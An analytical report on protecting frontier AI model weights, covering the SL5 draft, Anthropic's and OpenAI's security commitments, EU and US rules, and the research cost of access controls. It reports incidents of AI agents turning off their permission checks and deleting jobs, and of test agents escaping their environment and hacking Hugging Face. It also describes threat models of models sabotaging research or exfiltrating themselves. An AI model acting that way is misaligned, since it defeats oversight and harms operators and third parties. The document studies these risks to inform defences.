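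The limit is meant to prevent theft even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the model is much larger than the results that have to leave. Among other ways to keep those results small, they suggest keeping a model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and releasing only its final answer. They also suggest having a powerful model write a short plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside the enclave then code and run. The draft specifies confined physical or virtual machines for these outside experiments, so an ordinary container would apparently not be enough.

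#### Signed code on the chip

The draft extends the signing rule to the AI chips. Each chip in an enclave must check the signature of all the code it runs, down to the individual operations in a calculation, and must be able to stop the host computer from reading its memory. These requirements protect the weights on the chip if an attacker takes over the host, a threat that an ordinary sandbox doesn't address because it protects the host from a script that uses the GPU.

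Signing each operation isn't enough, because an attacker could combine operations that are harmless individually. Suppose one signed operation copies a block of weights into working memory and another returns the contents of working memory. Both have legitimate uses, but a hijacked host could get the block of weights by running the second operation right after the first. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. A chip could defend against it by accepting operations only in an approved order. Alternatively, the company could merge many small operations into larger programs and check that no program or combination of programs leaks data.

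Chips on the market don't yet meet these requirements. The draft notes that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on protections in the host's main processor, and that current products have no defence against composition attacks. It lists as an open question whether chips that meet the requirements will be available in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5.

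#### What the draft leaves open

The rule that code must be tested before anyone signs it depends on the quality of the tests, and the draft gives little detail about them. It cites a NIST control on developer testing, but the guidance it adds is mostly about hardware, such as detecting counterfeit parts. A company could sign a conversion script after a brief trial and claim to have followed the rule.

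Thiergart and colleagues haven't set a figure for the speed limit either, or decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. They also don't know whether checks on the order of operations will be practical for training and interpretability research, where the calculations change often.

All outside data must stay in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people review what the screening flags. This would include a public model that a researcher wants to study. The screening is supposed to find content designed to manipulate AI systems, such as poisoned training examples. According to the draft, doing this reliably is an unsolved research problem, and the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

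The draft's threat model also includes AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out. Version 0.1 has no measures specifically against them and relies on the overlap with defences against foreign states. That overlap is large for theft, since the speed limit applies whoever sends the data. It is smaller for sabotage, because a protected model that helps write the programs later tested and signed for the company's enclave could influence code that runs beside its own weights.

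## What have AI developers and regulators committed to?

No law requires developers to follow RAND's levels or the SL5 draft. AI companies have mostly written their own rules, called frontier safety frameworks. Twelve companies published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

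Stelling and colleagues graded what companies promise in their documents, not what they do, and protection against theft was only one part of the grade, so a company with a low score may still protect its weights well. But they found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for their most important decisions, and tend to commit to developing protections instead of naming them. It therefore matters whether a company is describing a control it already uses, promising to do something, or stating a goal. An inspector could check whether a control exists, and the public can sometimes see whether a company has kept a promise, but a company can miss a goal without breaking its word.

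Anthropic has been publishing statements about access to its weights since 2023, long enough to show how such statements change.

### From a recommendation to a control

In July 2023, Anthropic recommended two-party control and suggested that governments require it in contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for stronger safeguards and labelled them non-binding. The plans combined two-party control with hardware keys and included research tools that work without direct access to weights.

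These plans were for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. In its report on the new protections, published 22 months after the public recommendation, Anthropic described two-party control as a working system with permissions that expire automatically.

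The same report describes limits on outgoing bandwidth, which Anthropic called "preliminary" and more experimental than its other measures. The limits weren't yet low enough to make it very difficult to steal weights before anyone noticed, but Anthropic expected them to be "over time". It gave no figure, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. For the theft of a 250 GB model to take at least 30 days, a company would have to keep total output below about 350 MB an hour. RAND's example limit of 400 KB an hour is nearly 900 times stricter.

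Anthropic said it had added more than 100 controls. Its devices run only approved programs, and some changes to sensitive code need extra reviewers. Its model Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Anthropic also listed "reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks, so some ways around the controls still existed when it announced them.

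### Which insiders ASL-3 covers

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that it was about to apply. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, and a footnote defined them by their access, not their skill:

| Person | Category under the 2025 footnote | Covered by ASL-3? |
|---|---|---|
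| An employee who can't get access to systems that process weights | Basic insider | Yes |
| An employee who can request temporary access to such systems | Sophisticated insider | No |
| An employee with permanent access to such systems | Sophisticated insider | No |
| A criminal group that has stolen an employee's login | Outside attacker | Yes |

By this definition, the engineer who requests two hours of access is a sophisticated insider even if she knows nothing about hacking. Two-party control still applies to her and makes theft harder, but Anthropic no longer promised that its protections would be enough to stop her. ASL-3 therefore differs from RAND's SL3, which does aim to stop insiders.

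Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It thought the weapons danger at this level came from many people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards for everyone, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also argued that the few employees able to steal a model didn't change the risk much.

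The comparison with jailbreaks may well be right, but the argument about numbers is weaker. One person can post a model online, as happened with LLaMA, and then anyone can use it without safeguards. The company also can't recall the published file, whereas it can fix a jailbreak.

### The policy in force since July 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer stopped to add protections while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

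Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its own ASL-3 protections for model weights. It includes security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 only in its recommendations for the industry, for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. For models that could automate AI research, it also recommends that developers be able to stop malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, from stealing models or making unauthorized changes to them.

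Anthropic also promises a Risk Report every three to six months. It will either keep its practices consistent with the safeguards described in each report or report noteworthy changes. It can therefore weaken a control without breaking this promise if it reports the change, though it says it should try hard to prevent lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

Anthropic sets out its dated goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it last revised on 19 October 2026. The blogger thezvi complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these are "public goals" and not commitments. This is accurate, and Anthropic describes them similarly.

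| Subject | Said to be in place | Promise | Goal or recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Two-party approval, hardware keys, permissions that expire | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Central records of all critical development work, analysed by AI, by 1 January 2027 |
| Outgoing data | Bandwidth limits, with no published figure | As above | Limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult |
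| Code | Approved programs only on staff devices; extra review of some changes | As above | Most items on an unpublished list of security improvements, by 1 July 2027 |
| Isolated networks | Prototypes | None | Run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future" |
| Leading state attackers | Outside the scope of ASL-3 | Complete ambitious security research projects | Security roughly equal to SL4 across the industry |

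In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of its isolation goal from 15 May to 30 September so that its staff could work on broader security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to find out how much such networks would slow down work, but hadn't given them matching physical security. Anthropic considers the goal "broadly achieved", which is fair if the standard is a prototype.

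Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all of its internal token traffic and found one rare, harmless integrity error as a result. If the method works at scale, it could detect that somebody had swapped the model on a server, but it wouldn't help if the approved weights were already corrupt.

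### What the August 2026 Risk Report adds

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, has an appendix on weight security. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the appendix lists ten controls, including bandwidth limits, two-party approval, and a requirement that staff with powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but redacted them and didn't identify the six controls. There are good reasons to hide gaps from attackers, but readers have to assume that any given control probably has an undisclosed exception.

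The blog also describes two access failures. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key that let them use several Anthropic models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had accessed any weights. Separating permission to run a model from permission to read its weights is meant to protect the weights in such cases.

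In the other case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's use of AI and noticed the deletion only because the jobs were missing. The company thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. If an agent had quietly copied a file instead, no jobs would have gone missing to alert the company. Anthropic's monitoring still doesn't cover some staff and some work on sensitive machines.

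### Do the commitments cover cloud companies?

Anthropic runs Claude in data centres that belong to other companies. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this put it in breach of the policy then in force. Oliver Habryka runs the online forum LessWrong, where he published the argument:

1. ASL-3 promised strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams.
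2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres hold Claude's weights.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a running machine.
5. Anthropic was therefore not protected against some of the attackers it had named.

Habryka inferred from the many cloud regions offering Claude that many data centres hold its weights. A cloud company can accept a request in one region and run the model in another, so there may be fewer copies than he thought. That doesn't weaken his argument much, because it requires only one accessible copy.

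He had less evidence about what happens inside the data centres. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic could watch the machines through cameras or get access logs that the owner couldn't alter. Anthropic requires outside hosts to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, insider protections and approval for access. But the host's own staff operate many controls of this kind, so an executive who ordered a theft might override them. Confidential computing would be a stronger defence if it resisted physical attacks, which it didn't in 2024. Whether Anthropic's hosts had something better by 2025 isn't public.

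The weakest step in the argument may be the claim that the promise covered these companies. ASL-3 excluded about ten non-state groups that had state-level resources and could mount novel attacks using unknown software flaws. Habryka replied that a cloud company wouldn't need such an attack to steal from its own data centre, and that if Amazon and Google counted, the list would be much longer than ten. But the exclusion, as worded, depended on what a group could do, not on the method it would use. Google, at least, has the money and the security researchers to qualify for it.

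Anthropic's staff didn't rely on that exemption. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 applied to all cloud environments without exception. He later told Habryka that the May 2025 change on insiders addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the threat was outside the policy's scope. He understood "insider" to include people at partner companies who have authorized access, and cited a US government definition.

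Habryka considered this an extreme stretch of the word "insider". The policy's wording supports him, because it attached its definition of insiders to the phrase "internal employees". He also argued that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he didn't think thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to the weights. Habryka thought this missed the point, because the footnote referred to access to the systems that process weights, which a data centre executive can walk up to.

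They also disagreed about whether anyone would attempt such a theft. Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners or that executives would approve a theft. Habryka guessed that there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three had a capable team, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He also said that he didn't find Anthropic's choice especially reckless, but he objected that the company had promised more than it was doing.

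Habryka's argument about "insiders" fits the wording better, though the exemption for very capable groups might have kept Anthropic in compliance anyway. He didn't show that anyone could take the weights unnoticed. Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording in the next version. The 2026 rewrite dropped the detailed list of required controls, and version 3.4 doesn't define an insider or include a rule about cloud companies' staff.

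### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The Code, published in July 2025, is far more specific about weights than most company policies:

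| Part of the safety and security chapter | What a signatory agrees to do |
|---|---|
| Measure 6.1 | State which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing |
| Measure 6.2 | Apply the protections in Appendix 4, or others that achieve the same objectives |
| Appendix 4.2, stored weights | Keep a register of every device and location that holds them; encrypt them; raise an alert if someone copies them to an unmanaged device |
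| Appendix 4.3, interfaces to weights | Authorize only the people and software that need access, and audit this at least every six months; review the interfaces for leaks; use methods such as output limits |
| Appendix 4.4, insiders | Check the backgrounds of people who could read or change weights; sandbox models so that they can't copy themselves out |

These rules apply to unreleased weights. The background checks target employees with access, the group that Anthropic's 2025 standard left out. The rule on reviewing interfaces is similar to RAND's reviewed functions, and it would cover a conversion script that reads a secret checkpoint. It doesn't specify how low an output limit has to be.

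California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer, including by their own staff. The law doesn't list the controls, but the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework that covers cybersecurity.

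Fining companies for breaking their own rules makes voluntary promises legally binding, but it also rewards vague ones. It is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to use "appropriate controls" than a promise that "two people approve every copy", which a single log entry could disprove. The penalty may also not apply to a company's best-known policy. Anthropic, for example, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and its Responsible Scaling Policy relies on other documents to cover legal requirements that go beyond it.

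### Who checks?

Different outsiders examine different parts of Anthropic's security. Auditors have certified the company under standards such as ISO 27001, which cover how it manages information security as a whole. Anthropic also paid outside experts to audit the initial design of its ASL-3 controls, and they suggested important improvements. A design audit can't show how often staff bypass the finished system. To test that, Anthropic uses outside testers who simulate attacks, but the 2025 report doesn't give their results.

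The current policy also calls for a third party to review, about once a year, only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. A full outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, so redacting caveats about weight security does not alone trigger one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at any time. At least 200 employees see the unredacted text and can report problems.

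METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, has reviewed part of one report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticizes Anthropic's argument for missing the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The review doesn't cover weight security. According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has fixed. This kind of test would be the most useful for weight access too.

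Other companies offer even less to check. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero.

Statements about how secure the weights are remain estimates. The August Risk Report puts sophisticated insiders and states with novel attacks out of scope, and Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop these attackers. The Institute for Security and Technology's view that best practice falls short of SL5 is consistent with this. Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' systems, and it has an interest in describing its own gaps as normal for the industry. Its admission that it can't stop these attackers itself is more credible, since it gains little by making it.

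Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually have. By 15 December 2026, it plans to publish a proposal on how governments could support this kind of evaluation, including who pays the evaluators and how to protect their independence. To check the claims about weights, the evaluators would need to read the redacted caveats, inspect the access logs and try to copy a decoy checkpoint themselves.

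## What do the controls cost researchers, and how can the cost be reduced?

Most controls on weights make some job slower. Researchers wait for a colleague to approve a request, a reviewer to check a script, or somebody to release a chart from an isolated room. Nearly all of this waiting is done by researchers who have no intention of stealing anything.

| Task | What strict controls change | Main cost |
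|---|---|---|
| Converting a checkpoint | A colleague has to approve the job | Waiting |
| Debugging a script that reads weights | The engineer can't try small changes on the real file | Many more rounds of waiting |
| Interpretability research | Researchers lose tools that give full access to the weights | Rebuilding tools and planning experiments in advance |
| Work on an isolated network | The network needs its own machines and software | Duplicate equipment, some of it often idle |
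| Any sensitive action | From SL2, staff touch a security key again after a pause of, say, 60 seconds | Interruptions |
| Reviewing requests and scripts | Experienced engineers have to read them | Staff time |

Short waits add up quickly in debugging. Suppose an engineer needs 12 tries to find a bug. If she can change a line and run the script again, each try takes two minutes and she finishes in 24 minutes. If every new version needs a four-hour review before it can access the weights, the same 12 tries take 48 working hours, more than a week. The SL5 draft's ban on interactive coding in weight enclaves would create a similar problem for any bug that appears only with the real weights.

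Interpretability researchers may have to completely change how they work. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular debugging and interpretability software, meet none of its three SL3 alternatives (reviewed functions, limited output or an isolated network). The software could move to an isolated network, where RAND allows any code, but the researchers would then have to work on that network too.

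Separate copies of a running model also cost money. A 1 TB model needs at least 13 chips with 80 GB of memory each. Ten researchers can share one running copy through a restricted interface, but giving each her own copy, so that her code can't affect anyone else's work, takes at least 130 chips. Sharing can also save researchers the time it takes to load their own copies, as it did on the NDIF service.

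The controls become much more burdensome above SL3. RAND expects SL4 to require "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below it, because the company has to reduce what remains exposed until people can check all of it, often by hand. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the service running. RAND's example is a ban on connecting outside equipment to the isolated network, even to debug a critical fault.

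Thiergart and colleagues warn that training one model across several sites may be infeasible at SL5, because under their draft, large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted drives. Machines that train a model together normally exchange updates after every step, often within seconds. Thiergart and colleagues offer one suggestion, which they call speculative, of a form of training in which the sites exchange updates by drive once a day.

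### How long are the delays?

The debate about delays relies mostly on opinion. RAND warns that security review "may introduce a significant delay" but gives no figure. Its experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. Some thought a company could limit output without much effect on legitimate work, while others thought such limits would severely harm that work and wouldn't prevent theft.

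OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company's new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". OpenAI introduced them after AI agents it was testing broke out of their environment and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The requirements include tighter isolation, but also safety reviews and stronger evidence that models behave as intended, so isolation accounts for only part of the slowdown.

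OpenAI has taken related safety measures. It estimates that monitoring its most capable models takes extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of what those models use, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. A job on 1,000 chips would therefore need about 200 more. The company also paused some training for two weeks. Its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said that people couldn't proceed with their workloads until training runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

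A researcher with no other work to do loses 80 working hours in a two-week pause. If steady controls made the same researcher wait one hour a week, losing that much time would take about a year and a half. The comparison favours steady controls only if they would have prevented the pause, and the pause was about containing agents, not about who could read the weights.

None of these figures measures the delay from weight access controls. A company could easily measure it by recording when each request arrives and when someone approves it. Both the typical wait and the longest waits would be useful to know, because researchers can plan around a predictable one-hour wait more easily than an occasional wait of a day.

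### Speed and security at OpenAI

Competition gives companies a reason to keep such waits short. In a November 2026 article carried by The Indian Express, Reuters reported that OpenAI employees had been raising concerns about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter described warnings to senior leaders and the board. Some of the staff who gave the warnings concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

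One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. Researchers also often modified the sandboxes in which they tested models, and three people said the company didn't always check those changes for security problems.

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article carried by DT Next, reports that months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time.

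OpenAI told Reuters it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain model weights. In its reply to the New York Times, it recognized "a need to move faster" on security.

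In August 2026, OpenAI senior executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* gives the same share but calls them product engineers. The engineers used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to investigate suspected vulnerabilities and prepare fixes. The reassignment took a lot of staff time, even if it lasted only a few weeks, and OpenAI has since announced plans for another such effort.

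Most of the employees' accounts are anonymous, and people tend to remember their warnings better after something has gone wrong. The complaints concern code, documents and test environments, so they don't establish that OpenAI protected its weights badly. They do illustrate why companies tend to favor convenience. A shared repository saves engineers time every day, while separate ones help only when somebody breaks in. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts and gained access to some internal systems, including the shared repository.

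### When tight access hinders safety work

Strict access rules also slow down safety research. Developers increasingly ask outside organizations to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that these evaluators often get too little access, information and time, and so may miss a dangerous ability.

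Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The short window was probably due more to release schedules than to weight security, but access controls matter more when evaluators have so little time. If an evaluator has five working days, waiting one day for an account uses up a fifth of them.

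Limited access also makes each test less informative. Suppose that a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who can only read the model's answers needs about 3,000 tries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it, because

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

An evaluator who can also see log-probabilities can give the model that answer and, in one pass, calculate how likely the whole answer is by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. She has to know which answer to look for, and the log-probabilities leak a little information about the model's last layer. That risk seems small for a trusted evaluator with a limited number of queries.

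Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access so that developers and evaluators mean the same thing when they discuss access. Higher levels also include more information about the model and its training.

| Level | What the evaluator can use | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also log-probabilities, some intermediate values, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Models with significantly greater abilities |
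| AL3 | Also all intermediate values, gradients and custom loss functions | Major advances, or when the release depends on the results |

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same levels to assess security risks. The report, from the British defence institute RUSI, draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It rates the risk highest when evaluators can change a model's internals, and the risk of theft as high when they can read them. Even letting evaluators only question the model carries some risk, because someone could use the answers to train an imitation.

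Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of these threats are hypothetical, and their ratings are expert judgments. They warn that developers' security concerns and evaluators' lack of information are stifling outside evaluation, even though Google's support for the project and AI developers' participation in the workshops might have led them to favour tight control. The first recommendation in RUSI's summary is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

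The two papers define the highest level of access differently. Hurel and colleagues include reading the weights, while Charnock and colleagues' list of white-box methods includes intermediate values, gradients and custom loss functions, but not a copy of the weights. A developer can offer everything on that list while keeping the weights on its own servers, though the interface would still need an output limit. An evaluator's loss function could even run on her own machine, as it does with Tinker.

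Both papers recommend familiar controls, including accounts that expire, least privilege and records of what evaluators do. Charnock and colleagues add on-site work and a coordinator on the developer's staff, so that the evaluator doesn't have to negotiate with several departments. Hurel and colleagues suggest using environments that can't export data and checking the evaluator's security before access begins. With shared standards, developers and evaluators wouldn't have to renegotiate these terms for each model.

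These remedies take staff time too, and Charnock and colleagues concede that developers may lack people with the right experience. They think practices from other industries can probably solve the security problems, but they don't test this with a frontier model. Some of the more advanced tools are still awkward to use. For example, secure enclaves, which let evaluators analyse a model without exposing it, require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

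### Strict rules for fewer jobs

A company can reserve its strictest rules for its most sensitive models. The SL5 draft, for example, keeps less capable models outside the enclaves. Its task force also wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, so they can prepare buildings and chips now without yet working under the full restrictions.

The danger is classifying a model too late. A model may become dangerous halfway through training, after copies have spread under looser rules, and moving the original into an enclave doesn't secure those copies. RAND raises the possibility of protecting potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them. This is safer, but a team with a deadline will have a reason to argue that its model belongs in the lower tier.

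Researchers can also test their code on small or public models. If the engineer with the bug made 10 of her 12 tries on a public model and only the last two on the secret one, she would need about eight hours and 20 minutes instead of 48 hours. This doesn't help with problems that appear only at full size, such as a script that works on one chip but fails when the model is spread over 13. An interpretability result from a small model may also not hold for a larger one. The public model also needs its own sandbox.

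#### An illustration with 40 requests

At a hypothetical company, engineers make 40 requests a week for jobs that read weights, and each request waits four hours for approval. Thirty-five of the requests are for the same few conversions. The company reviews those conversions once, restricts each one to a set script, destination and list of checkpoints, and lets the conversion service start them immediately. Only the five unusual requests still need a person to approve them.

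| | People approve every request | People approve only exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that wait | 40 | 5 |
| Total waiting time per week | 160 hours | 20 hours |
| Approver's time per request | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Approvers' total time per week | 6 hours 40 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |

Waiting falls by 87.5 percent, and the approvers can spend three times as long on each unusual request and still do less work overall. The engineers wouldn't gain a full 140 hours of working time, because they presumably do something else while they wait. The shorter wait matters most when one job depends on another. Five conversions in a row would otherwise add 20 working hours, or two and a half days, to an experiment.

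The service could also produce 35 complete models a week without anyone reviewing any of the requests. Pre-approval should therefore cover a fixed number of copies, each with a deletion date. An attacker with an engineer's login could start a routine job without a colleague noticing, though the result would go to a guarded store that the attacker couldn't read with that login. A flaw in the approved script would affect every conversion until somebody found it.

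The list of routine jobs is also likely to grow. Researchers may ask for additions, such as a choice of output folder or an optional package, until the approved service can run almost anything. Each new option needs the same review as a new script.

### Faster checks and emergency access

For the requests that remain, software can do part of the approver's work. A simple program can confirm in seconds that a script's hash is on the approved list and that the output will go to a guarded store. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026), OpenAI uses AI to validate code changes, search for excessive permissions and sort almost all initial security alerts, but people still make the high-impact decisions. OpenAI advises other organizations to start with scans that can't change anything, and to let software act on its findings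 only later and within limits.

An attacker who knows the rules can write a request that satisfies them all. Software also can't easily check whether the serving team needs another copy of the model, but the approver can ask the team.

Some work is too urgent to wait for even a fast approver. If the service fails at night, an engineer may need to inspect a running model immediately. The company can give her access without prior approval and have someone else review the records the next day. Because that review can't undo a theft, emergency access should skip the wait for approval but keep the restricted interface and the output limit.

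The company should also count how often each team uses the emergency process. If a team uses it before every deadline, either the ordinary process is too slow or the team is avoiding it for convenience.

### Unofficial copies

Staff who find the rules too slow may look for a shortcut. RAND notes that researchers may copy weights to a separate server to use them, and that the company may not be tracking those copies. An engineer who keeps a converted checkpoint in her own folder can use it without waiting for approval. She may mean no harm, but her copy has no expiry date or output limit. If each of 100 researchers independently had a 2 percent chance of doing this in a given year, the chance of at least one such copy would be 87 percent.

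Removing direct read access, as SL3 requires, prevents the simplest way around the controls. People can still ask for a week of access when they need an hour, or leave a job running to avoid requesting access again. A company that notices such habits should shorten the permissions and also find out what its staff were waiting for. A rule that adds four hours to every job may leave the weights less safe than one that adds ten minutes, if the longer wait leads even one person to keep a private copy.
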